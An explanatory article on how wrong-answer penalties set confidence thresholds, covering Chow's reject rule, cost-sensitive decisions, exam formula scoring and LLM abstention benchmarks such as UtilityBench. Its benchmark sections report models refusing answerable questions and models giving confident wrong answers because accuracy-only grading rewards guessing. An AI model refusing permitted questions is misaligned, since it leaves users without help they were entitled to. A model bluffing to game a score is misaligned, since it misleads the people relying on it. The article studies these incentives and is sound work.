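# Wrong-answer penalties and the confidence thresholds they imply for answering

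## How a penalty turns into a confidence threshold

A wrong-answer penalty is a deduction for an incorrect answer on a test where a blank loses no points. It is meant to discourage guessing. When a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, anyone who wants points should answer every question, including those they know nothing about. When a wrong answer loses points, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is high enough, and the size of the penalty determines how high it must be.

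Examiners have deducted marks for wrong answers for about a century. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples India's JEE, NEET and GATE examinations and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. The paper is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models often give a confident false answer when "I don't know" would serve the user better, and most of the benchmarks developers use to compare them give no credit for "I don't know".

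A student or chatbot earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses c points for a wrong answer, and earns 0 for abstaining, which means leaving a blank or writing "I don't know". The wrong-answer penalty is c, and the answerer's confidence, p, is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct.

### The break-even point

Before deciding whether to answer, a test-taker has to settle on what the answer would be. As long as every wrong answer costs the same, the best candidate is simply the most probable one, and p is the probability of that candidate. Giving it gains 1 point with probability p and loses c points with probability 1 − p. On average, then, answering is worth

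p − (1 − p)c

and abstaining is worth 0. Answering pays when the expression is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + c) > c, which is to say

p > c/(1 + c).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. When p = t, the two choices are worth the same. The penalty that produces a given threshold is c = t/(1 − t), which is the ordinary formula for odds. Something 75% likely has odds of three to one in its favour, so a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3.

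| Penalty c | Confidence threshold t | Chance of error at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1/4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 19 | 95% | 5% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

The top row is ordinary accuracy marking, where any chance of being right makes it worth answering. Kalai and colleagues prove the general version, with a proof they call trivial. If a grader marks answers only right or wrong and gives abstentions nothing, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the answerer believes about the correct answer.

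As the threshold t rises, the penalty c climbs slowly and then very fast. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% adds 2 points to the penalty, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 80. This is because 1 + c equals 1/(1 − t), so it doubles each time the tolerable chance of error halves. No finite penalty raises the threshold to 100%. A penalty chosen by feel can also be far too low when the intended threshold is high. For example, an examiner who wants 99% confidence might set a penalty of 10, which looks harsh but implies a threshold of only about 91%.

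Even specialists can get the conversion wrong. The 2025 preprint by Kalai's group pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula in the same passage gives a penalty of 3 for that threshold, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later *Nature* article by the same four authors, gives the correct figure.

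### Three scales with one incentive

Some papers use scales other than 1, 0, −c. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues mostly give credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors, so a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t, and a wrong answer earns 0. They call the two schemes "strategically equivalent" but prefer the credit because t is itself the confidence threshold, which leaves the test-taker nothing to convert. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, one should answer when more than 75% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for a wrong one. The advantage of this version is that the expected score for answering simplifies to p − t, where p is the probability of being right.

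Suppose a test-taker is asked what year the Suez Canal opened and is 85% sure it was 1869. The threshold is 75%, so c = 3.

| Scale | Correct / abstain / wrong | Expected score for answering | Score for abstaining | Gain from answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 / 0 / −3 | 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 / 0.75 / 0 | 0.85 | 0.75 | +0.10 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 / 0 / −0.75 | 0.85 × 0.25 − 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

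Answering is better on all three scales. If the test-taker is only 60% sure, the gains from answering become −0.60, −0.15 and −0.15, so abstaining is better on all three. The scales always agree because each can be turned into the others by shifting and rescaling the scores. Subtracting t from every outcome on the credit scale gives the scale of Terven and colleagues, and dividing that by 1 − t gives the penalty scale. The shift changes the scores for answering and abstaining by the same amount, and dividing both by a positive number doesn't change which is larger.

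The choice of scale does change how the results look. On the penalty scale, answering nothing scores 0, so a negative total shows that the system would have done better to abstain throughout. On the credit scale, answering nothing scores t, so a system that never answers gets 0.90 at a 90% threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives results on both scales where the choice affects how they read, because the possible gain over abstaining shrinks on the credit scale as the threshold rises. Even a perfect test-taker can beat one that answers nothing by only 1 − t, which is 0.1 at a 90% threshold. On the penalty scale, the largest possible gain stays at 1, while the lowest possible score is −c. An average over several thresholds can therefore rank two systems differently depending on the scale, even though the incentive on each question is identical.

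### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, derived the threshold in 1957, long before language models, for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character, which someone could then rescan or check by eye. The 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel, both reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), are the classic statement of what engineers now call Chow's rule.

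Chow started from something more general than a single penalty. The designer assigns a loss to every pairing of a true character with a decision, and these losses may all differ: reading a four as an asterisk, in Chow's example, may be less serious than reading it as a nine. For each scanned character the machine works out the expected loss of every possible decision, rejection included, and takes the smallest. When all errors share one cost, all rejections another and all correct readings a third, this procedure collapses into a single cut-off. The machine should accept the most probable character if its probability reaches

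(cost of an error − cost of a rejection) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading).

On the penalty scale, an error has a loss of c, a rejection has a loss of 0, and a correct answer has a loss of −1, since a gain is a negative loss. The ratio is then c/(1 + c), as before.

Chow's 1970 paper states the threshold as a tolerated chance of error, t, instead of a required confidence. Chow rejects when the top probability falls below 1 − t, where t is the cost of a rejection minus that of a correct reading, divided by the cost of an error minus that of a correct reading. On the penalty scale, t equals 1/(1 + c), the value in the last column of the table of penalties. Later work on classifiers often keeps this convention; *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the threshold to the same ratio. A "rejection threshold" of 0.2 in such a paper usually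 means a confidence threshold of 0.8.

Abstaining also gives up some correct answers, since the machine would have read some of the rejected characters correctly. Chow showed in the 1970 paper that, at the margin, the number of errors avoided per extra rejection equals the tolerated chance of error. With c = 4, a question right at the threshold has a 20% chance of going wrong. Abstaining on five such questions avoids one error on average, worth 4 points, and gives up four correct answers, also worth 4 points. The first rejections avoid the most errors because they remove the most doubtful cases, and each further cut of the same size in the error rate takes more rejections.

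Chow's paper also shows that with n possible answers, a threshold at or below 1/n never calls for leaving the question blank, because the most probable answer has a probability of at least 1/n. A blank therefore never gives a higher expected score than the best guess when the penalty is 1/4 on a five-option question or 1/3 on a four-option question. Chow also proved that if the probabilities are right, the share of wrong answers among those given cannot exceed the tolerated chance of error.

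### Coverage and accuracy

Scoring a whole test takes two more quantities. Coverage is the share of questions that the test-taker answers. Accuracy on answered questions, here a, is the share of those answers that are right. Each answered question brings in a − (1 − a)c on average, by the same arithmetic as for a single question, and the unanswered ones bring in nothing. Since a − (1 − a)c equals (1 + c)(a − t), and 1 + c equals 1/(1 − t),

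average score = coverage × (a − t)/(1 − t).

Moon uses this identity, as do Terven and colleagues, but their scales don't require the division by 1 − t. Coverage cannot be negative, so the sign of the score depends on a − t alone. A system beats always abstaining only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is higher than the threshold. Answering more questions at the same accuracy makes a gain or loss larger but cannot turn one into the other.

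Usually it does change. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a penalty of c = 4 points per wrong answer, so the confidence threshold is t = 0.8. A system that answers 60 questions, with 51 right and 9 wrong, scores 51 − 36 = 15 points, or 0.15 per question on the test. The identity gives the same average: 0.6 × (0.85 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.15. If the system also answers the other 40 and gets 24 of them right, it has 75 right and 25 wrong answers in total. Its score falls to 75 − 100 = −25, which is lower than the 0 it would get for leaving every question blank.

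A system can also get a positive score while answering questions it should have skipped. Suppose the system was right 95% of the time on 40 of the original 60 answers and 65% of the time on the other 20. The 40 alone would have produced 38 correct answers, 2 errors and 30 points, twice the actual total. The system's overall accuracy of 85% was above the threshold, but it should have abstained on the 20 questions where its accuracy was below it. A system beats the always-abstain score if its average accuracy on the questions it answers is above t, but to get the best possible score it has to apply the threshold to each question separately.

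The identity holds for one threshold at a time. Terven and colleagues, whose main tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%, warn against combining pooled coverage and error figures with the mean threshold. They compute the score at each threshold and then average the scores.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule "answer when p exceeds t" is good advice only for a test-taker who wants to maximize expected points, knows the penalty, and has a reliable estimate of p.

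People do not always want the highest expected score, and a candidate who dreads losing marks may leave questions blank even when their confidence is well above the threshold. Test-takers also need to know the penalty, c. Someone who is 60% confident gains 0.2 points on average by answering when c = 1 but loses 0.6 when c = 3, so without knowing c they can't tell whether 60% is enough to justify answering. Kalai and colleagues point out that graders of language models have traditionally applied error penalties at the scoring stage, without disclosing them to the model.

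The hardest requirement to meet is that p be trustworthy, or calibrated. In a calibrated system, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) observes that Chow's 1970 derivation assumes complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people working on real problems usually lack. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the probabilities contain mistakes, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposed using separate thresholds for different classes instead.

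An overconfident system can follow the rule and still lose points. Let c = 4, so that the threshold is 80%, and suppose a system is 90% confident in each of its answers. It should answer, and if its confidence is accurate, it will average 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5 points a question. But if only 70% of such answers are right, it will average 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. Over a hundred questions, it would then lose about 50 points instead of gaining 50. Terven and colleagues likewise note that their own scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model's confidence matches its real chance of success.

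The rule doesn't strictly need perfect calibration, though, only a correct judgment of which side of the threshold the true probability lies on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that under Chow's rule with a cut-off of 0.8, once the probability is clearly above 0.8, finding out whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't change the decision. A system that claims 99% confidence and is right 85% of the time is badly calibrated, but it still correctly chooses to answer at an 80% threshold. At a 90% threshold, it would lose points by answering when it should abstain.

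Calibration alone is also not enough to earn a good score. A system that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but with c = 4 it abstains on every question and scores 0. To score higher, it would have to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Overestimating p can also lose far more points than underestimating it. A system that is right 90% of the time but estimates 70% will abstain at c = 4 and forgo an average of half a point per question. Underconfidence can never forgo more than 1 point on a question or bring the expected score below that of always abstaining. Overconfidence has no such limit, because the average score on an answer falls short of the score predicted by the system's confidence by (confidence − accuracy) × (1 + c). If confidence is 20 percentage points too high, this shortfall is 0.4 points per answer at c =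 1, 1 point at c = 4, and 20 points at c = 99.

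## Setting the penalty from the costs of an error and of no answer

Abstaining is worth 0 on the penalty scale, but outside an exam it usually has some other value. A customer who gets no answer from a company's chatbot may phone the support line, which costs the company money. A doctor whose diagnostic software abstains may order a test that settles the question. To choose a penalty for a real use, one first has to value a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. The values can be in any unit, such as dollars or minutes, as long as all three share the same unit and zero point.

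The confidence threshold is then Chow's cut-off, written with values instead of costs:

t = (abstention − wrong) / (correct − wrong).

On the penalty scale, where abstaining is worth 0, this reduces to c/(1 + c). The conversion c = t/(1 − t) gives the penalty for any other set of values:

c = (abstention − wrong) / (correct − abstention).

The top line is what an error loses compared with abstaining, and the bottom line is what a correct answer gains compared with abstaining.

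Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and an error costs 3.

| What follows an abstention | Value of abstaining | Threshold t | Equivalent penalty c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing gained or lost | 0 | 75% | 3 |
| A needless refusal: the user must look elsewhere | −0.5 | 62.5% | 1.67 |
| A search or a referral | 0.4 | 85% | 5.67 |

The loss from an error is the same in every row, but the right penalty is more than three times as large in the last row as in the second. The 0.4 could be the value of a search that subtracts 0.2 and leaves the system right 90% of the time, since 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.4.

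The formula only makes sense if abstaining is better than a wrong answer and worse than a correct one. If abstaining is as bad as an error, the system should always answer, and if it is as good as a correct answer, the system never needs to answer. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule that an option is never worth choosing if another one is at least as good whatever the truth is.

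### What an abstention is worth

People can easily leave the value of abstaining at 0 without asking whether that is right. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, define separate scores for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, but keep the refusal score at 0 throughout, even on medical licensing exam questions. They reason that deferring a risky decision often avoids both gains and losses.

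In medicine, though, giving no answer can do serious harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested language models on cases in which a primary-care doctor consults a specialist. Individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which summarises the results, more than 80% of these errors were omissions, meaning that the model left out something it should have recommended. A hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model tested. That figure assumes that nobody steps in. Most real abstentions would do less harm, because a patient who hears "I don't know" can still see a doctor.

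*IatroBench* (2026) scores medical answers for harm by omission on a scale from 0 to 4. In one of its harm-reduction scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 4, while five other models scored 1 or 2. Scores like these could supply the missing value for abstentions.

Abstaining can also be worth more than 0, because a system that doesn't answer can do something else. *RADE* (2026) lists alternatives such as asking the user for missing information, searching another source, calling a stronger model and requesting human review. Each has its own cost and its own chance of leading to a correct answer. The formula should use the value of the best available option. In the example above, if a search worth 0.4 is possible, it replaces a plain "I don't know" worth 0.

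### The treatment threshold and cost-sensitive classification

Doctors face the same calculation when they have to decide on a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer published the treatment threshold for this decision in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the classic version, which has four outcomes, because the patient may or may not have the disease and the doctor may or may not treat. The benefit, B, is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. The harm, H, is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above

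1 / (1 + B/H).

If H is the harm of treating a healthy patient and B is the benefit of treating a sick one, the threshold for treatment is H/(H + B). This equals c/(1 + c), where the penalty c is H/B. If the harm is a quarter of the benefit, the penalty is 1/4 and the threshold is 20%.

Separating the four outcomes is also useful in question answering, because the value of abstaining can depend on whether the withheld answer was right. The second row of the table assumes that the user loses 0.5 either way. If the user loses 0.5 only when the withheld answer was right, then B is 1.5, H is 3, and the penalty is 2, which raises the threshold from 62.5% to 66.7%.

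*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of testing the patient first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test and act on the result if it is in between. The reliability and risks of the test determine how far apart the thresholds are. Similarly, a chatbot with a search tool has little reason to search when it is nearly certain, or when a search is unlikely to change what it does.

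Elkan's paper applies the calculation to machine learning, where "cost-sensitive" classifiers choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. It shows that in a two-way decision the four costs affect the choice only by setting the threshold, so one penalty can replace a whole table of costs. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, write the threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. In their main example, cancer screening, a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If it is nine times worse, the screen should flag any patient whose probability of cancer is above 10%.

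### Why costs differ between questions

Elkan also gives an example in which the costs change from case to case. A bank must approve or refuse a credit card transaction. Approving a legitimate one earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Refusing a legitimate transaction costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should approve a $10 purchase if it is at least 60% sure it is legitimate. The threshold is about 85% for a $100 purchase and about 96% for a $1,000 purchase.

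Questions to a language model vary in the same way. A wrong answer about a film's release date does little harm, while a wrong drug dose can kill someone. The same wrong answer can also harm some people more than others. But high stakes don't always require a high threshold, because the penalty is the ratio of the loss from an error to the gain from a correct answer, both measured against abstaining. If an error on a medical question loses 100 and a correct answer gains 25, the penalty is 4, the same as for a trivial question where an error loses 4 and a correct answer gains 1. The threshold rises only when the loss grows by a larger factor than the gain.

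Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, suggest estimating the costs of an error and an abstention by asking what an organisation would pay to avoid one of each. Their example is medical diagnosis, where the average malpractice payout is about $500,000 and about two thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error. They assume one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses and one error per 100. Each error then has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of leading to a lawsuit, which makes its expected cost $333.

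This estimate shows how to break an unfamiliar cost into parts that someone has measured, but it is too low for most purposes because it covers only the cost of lawsuits and leaves out harm to patients who never sue. Even as an estimate of lawsuit costs it is rough, since the same passage first gives a figure of about $1,000. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth $50 more than a referral. An error cost of $333 then gives a penalty of 6.7 and a threshold of 87%, while $1,000 gives a penalty of 20 and a threshold of 95%.

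When the costs are this uncertain, it makes sense to try a range. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, did so for a system that sends IT support tickets to a department or hands them to a person. Gupta combined four possible costs of human handling with four possible costs of sending a ticket to the wrong department, chose the best policy for each combination on one set of tickets, and tested it on another. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the chosen policy cost less than either routing every ticket automatically or handing every ticket to a person. The best cut-off for abstaining varied greatly with the assumed costs.

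A small error in the threshold also does fairly little harm. If the right penalty is 4 but a system answers at 75% confidence instead of 80%, the error affects only questions where its confidence is between 75% and 80%. On each of those, the system loses at most a quarter of a point on average by answering.

### UtilityBench

Estimating dollar costs for each question is impractical for a benchmark with thousands of them. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead had language models compare the questions with each other. Half of its 15,000 items are answerable questions from 17 existing datasets in areas such as medicine, law and coding. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should decline, for example because they omit necessary information or rest on a false premise.

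A correct answer earns 1 point and so does a proper refusal. A wrong answer loses L points, where L differs for each item, and refusing an answerable question loses C points, which the main tests set at 2. For an answerable question, the general formula gives

t = (L − C) / (1 + L).

To find L, the researchers showed model judges four items at a time and asked them to imagine an ordinary adult relying on a wrong answer. The judges picked the item where this would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. This method, called best–worst scaling, avoids asking for absolute ratings. Two models judged each set, and others joined when the two disagreed. The researchers then used a statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, to turn these choices into one continuous scale. They set the median item at L = 2, citing psychological findings that people weigh losses about twice as heavily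 as gains. The resulting values of L range from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1.

As a check, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of comparisons for 1,500 of the items. The rank correlation between their ordering and the models' was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The students and models also tended to agree on the order of items from the same source, beyond broad differences such as medicine mattering more than trivia. When the researchers shuffled the models' scores among items from the same source, none of 9,999 shuffles produced a correlation as high.

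This is decent evidence for the order of the items but much weaker evidence for the sizes of their costs. In the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio between two items' costs reflects how reliably judges pick one over the other. If every judge agreed that losing $10 is slightly worse than losing $9, the fitted costs would be far apart. The students also weren't specialists in medicine or law, so they may have shared some of the models' misjudgments.

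#### Results for 20 models

Lei and colleagues score each model with a metric called UtilityAUC. They rank a model's responses by a measure such as its confidence, keep the top-ranked ones, replace the rest with abstentions, and average the points over every possible cut-off. They rescale the result so that 0 is the worst possible outcome and 1 the best. In the main comparison, the ranking only separates answers from refusals. All 20 models ran with little or no reasoning and received a hint to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. The table shows eight of them.

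| Model | UtilityAUC | Correct on answerable questions | Refused when refusal was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 61.7% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.820 | 60.6% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.779 | 70.0% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 0.757 | 61.0% | 88.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.748 | 60.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 | 0.735 | 60.8% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75.0% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.635 | 59.8% | 59.5% |

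GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly of the 20 models but scored slightly below the older GPT-5, because it also answered many questions that it should have refused. One such question asked for the best treatment for a woman with hand tremors but didn't give a diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a drug and lost 14.56 points, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused. Turning on reasoning in four models raised their accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 percentage points, but they refused fewer of the questions they should have refused. Their overall scores changed by between −0.06 and +0.03.

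Telling models to think about the consequences had a weak and uneven effect. Lei and colleagues told four models to assess the harm a wrong answer could do and to be more cautious when it was high. Compared with no added instruction, this raised two models' scores by more than 0.1 and the other two by about 0.01 or less. The simpler hint about having enough information did better in three of the four models. Neither instruction gave values for L or C, so the experiment tests whether models can judge the costs themselves, not whether they can use stated costs.

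#### The choice of refusal cost

With C = 2 and a median L of 2, the formula gives a threshold of zero or below on about half of all items. On any answerable question among them, even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores at least as high as a refusal. One question described two cocktails and asked what kind of drink they were. A wrong answer would have lost 1.07 points, but Gemini 3.6 Flash refused and lost 2. It is hard to think of a real user who would find a refusal nearly twice as bad as a wrong answer to this question.

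The problem is less severe for a model that can't tell whether a question is answerable. If it thinks the chances are even, refusing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and at the median error cost the general formula gives a threshold of (−0.5 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 50%. Much of the benchmark therefore tests whether models can recognise unanswerable questions. The two highest-scoring models were also the two that most often refused when they should have.

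Lei and colleagues recalculated the rankings from the same model responses for values of C from 0 to 64. The order hardly changed between 0.5 and 4. Larger shifts began at 8 and became substantial from 16. Cautious models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash do best when refusals do little harm, and GPT-5.6 Sol climbs as refusals become more harmful. The main ranking therefore doesn't depend on C being exactly 2, although a company for which refusals are very harmful might choose a different model.

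The benchmark is also limited by using the same C and the same value for a correct answer on every question. Refusing to help in a medical emergency loses 2 points, the same as refusing the cocktail question. The benchmark therefore accounts for differences between errors, but it will tend to set the threshold too high where a correct answer is especially valuable or not answering is especially harmful.

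### Round penalties and double counting

Anyone who picks a round penalty should calculate its threshold before using it, as Moon does for penalties of 1, 3 and 4. With a penalty of 4, for example, they can then ask whether users would want an answer that has a one in five chance of being wrong.

Even a well-estimated cost ratio can lead to the wrong penalty. Gupta's main analysis gives a correct routing a cost of 0, human handling a cost of 1, and a wrong department a cost of 5. The formula gives a penalty of (−1 + 5)/(0 + 1) = 4, not 5, because the penalty compares an error with abstaining rather than with a correct answer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a convenient version for this situation: the threshold is 1 minus the cost of human review divided by the cost of an error, or 80% here.

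Another common mistake is counting the same cost twice. Gupta's figure of 5 already includes the human handling that a misrouted ticket eventually needs. Adding the cost of that handling again would raise the figure to 6 and the threshold to 83%.

The user's own checking time is especially easy to count twice. Suppose a correct answer saves the user 10 minutes of checking, and a wrong answer leaves them 30 minutes worse off than if they had checked for themselves. Relative to checking for themselves, a correct answer is worth +10, a wrong one −30 and an abstention 0, so the threshold is 75%. A designer might also score an abstention as −10 because the user now has to check, but the +10 for a correct answer already includes those 10 minutes. Counting them twice lowers the threshold to 50%.

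Elkan found a related mistake in a dataset of German loan applicants. The published costs are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's money unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the cost should be the same in both cases. The 1 is a missed profit, measured from a different starting point than the other costs.

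As a result, the total costs are wrong, but the threshold is still correct. The published costs give a threshold of 5/6, the same as counting a repaid loan as a gain of 1, a default as a loss of 5 and any refusal as 0. The missed profit distorts the decision only if it is counted twice, as a gain from lending and as a cost of refusing, which lowers the threshold to 5/7. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, still uses the same 5-to-1 costs.

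## Marking schemes in human examinations

Examiners usually base the penalty for a wrong answer on the number of options, and rarely on the harm an error would do. Under formula scoring, a wrong answer to a question with k options loses 1/(k − 1) of a point, which is 1/4 with five options, 1/3 with four, and a whole point on a true/false question. The aim is to measure what students know without rewarding luck.

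### Formula scoring

Schools began using multiple-choice tests more than a century ago, and critics objected that students could pick up marks by guessing. The psychologists Louis Thurstone, in 1919, and Karl Holzinger, in 1924, wrote two of the early papers on correcting for this. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, a teaching guide for people who set exams, explains the original reasoning. It assumes that a student either knows the answer or picks one at random. On a four-option question, one random pick in four is right, so three wrong answers suggest that the student also got about one right by luck. Subtracting a point for every three wrong answers takes the lucky point back. With R right answers and W wrong ones, the score is

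R − W/(k − 1).

In Frary's example, a student gets 25 questions right and 12 wrong on a 50-question test with five options per question, and leaves 13 blank. The formula assumes that the 12 wrong answers came from 15 blind guesses and that the other three guesses were right, so it subtracts three points and lowers the score from 25 to 22.

A penalty of 1/(k − 1) gives a confidence threshold of exactly 1/k, which is also the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing is therefore worth the same as leaving a blank:

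1/k − (1 − 1/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 1/k − 1/k = 0.

A student who can rule out even one option is above the threshold and should guess. The gains on a five-option question are as follows.

| Options ruled out | Chance of guessing right | Average gain over a blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | +0.0625 |
| 2 | 33% | +0.167 |
| 3 | 50% | +0.375 |
| 4 | 100% | +1 |

The gain from a single guess is small but adds up over many questions. In another of Frary's examples, a student eliminates one option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the remaining three. On average the student gets 5 right and 10 wrong, for a gain of 1⅔ points.

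For years, exam instructions told students not to guess if they were unsure. Frederick Davis, an expert on testing, pointed out in 1967 that students who obeyed would tend to score lower than equally able students who ignored the advice. Later instructions told students to answer whenever they could eliminate an option or had a hunch, and to leave a question blank only if they would be picking at random.

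Frary calls the formula's older name, "correction for guessing", a misnomer. A formula score doesn't estimate what the student would have got on a fill-in-the-blank test, because it still includes the gains from informed guesses. The formula also doesn't remove luck from an individual student's score. Students who guess blindly on 40 four-option questions will average 0, the score they would all get by leaving the questions blank, but the standard deviation is about 3.7 points, so some will gain several points and others will lose several.

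Students with false beliefs do worse than those who know nothing. A student who wrongly rules out the correct option and guesses among the rest is certain to lose 1/(k − 1).

The penalty also shrinks as the number of options grows. When a question requires a written answer, a blind guess has almost no chance of being right, so the formula gives a penalty of almost 0. Formula scoring is therefore no help in choosing a penalty for open-ended questions, including most questions people put to a chatbot.

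### The thresholds of well-known exams

The College Board used formula scoring for both the American SAT and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams. AP exams used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer on five-option questions and a third on four-option ones, according to College Explorations (2010), a blog about college admissions. These deductions ended with the May 2011 exams (College Board, 2010). The SAT deducted a quarter of a point on its five-option questions until 2016, when the College Board's *Redesigned SAT Advising and Admission Handbook* listed "No Penalty for Guessing" among the main changes to the test.

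The table compares these schemes with those of two Indian entrance exams, JEE Main for engineering colleges and NEET for medical schools. It also includes the scheme used in the AMC 10 and AMC 12, which are American mathematics contests for secondary-school students.

| Exam | Right / blank / wrong | Options | Penalty c | Threshold t | Blind guess compared with a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
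| SAT before 2016 | 1 / 0 / −1/4 | 5 | 1/4 | 20% | 0 |
| AP before 2011 | 1 / 0 / −1/4 | 5 | 1/4 | 20% | 0 |
| AP before 2011 | 1 / 0 / −1/3 | 4 | 1/3 | 25% | 0 |
| JEE Main and NEET | 4 / 0 / −1 | 4 | 1/4 | 20% | +0.25 marks |
| AMC 10 and AMC 12 | 6 / 1.5 / 0 | 5 | 1/3 | 25% | −0.30 marks |

The Indian exams use a penalty that would make blind guessing worth zero marks on average if questions had five options, but their multiple-choice questions have four. A blind guess therefore has a 25% chance of being right, which is above the 20% threshold for answering, and earns 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 marks on average. Candidates maximize their expected score by answering every one of these questions. Over 100 questions, blind guessing would earn an average of 25 of the 400 available marks, compared with 100 if there were no penalty. To reduce that average to zero, the exams would have to deduct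 1⅓ marks per error instead of 1.

The AMC contests use the credit scale, giving 6 marks for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer, so the threshold is 1.5/6 = 25%. A blind guess among five options averages 1.2 marks, less than a blank earns. Ruling out one option raises the average to exactly 1.5, so a contestant has to rule out two before guessing is better than leaving a blank. An AMC contestant needs slightly more confidence to answer than an SAT candidate did.

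Other universities and countries use similar schemes. The University of Antwerp lists deductions for a wrong answer of 1/3 on questions with four options, 1/2 with three and 1 with two. An article on the economics site VoxEU mentions negative marking in Turkish and Finnish entrance exams.

None of the thresholds in the table is above 25%, so students should answer even when they think their answer is probably wrong. These exam penalties would be far too low for an assistant whose users need it to be 80% sure before it answers. That threshold requires a penalty of 4, which is 16 times the SAT's.

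### Does formula scoring measure knowledge better?

The main alternative to penalizing wrong answers is number-right scoring, which counts correct answers and ignores errors. Researchers compare the two on reliability (how consistently a test ranks the same people) and validity (how well it measures what it is supposed to measure).

If every student answers every question, formula scoring and counting right answers produce the same ranking. With N questions and no blanks, W is N − R, so the formula score is (kR − N)/(k − 1), which increases with R. Any advantage of formula scoring must therefore come from questions left blank.

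Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, which became a widely cited journal article in 1975, called the old assumption that students either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". Lord's argument that blanks could help needs a weaker condition, which the dissertation *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* spells out: students leave a question blank only if they would have guessed completely at random under number-right scoring. If so, formula scoring and number-right scoring give the same information on average, but luck affects formula scores less.

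Suppose two students each know 60 answers on a 100-question test with four options and have no idea about the other 40. Under number-right scoring, both should guess on all 40. Each gets 70 right on average, but with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so they can easily finish several marks apart. Under formula scoring, both can leave the 40 blank and score exactly 60.

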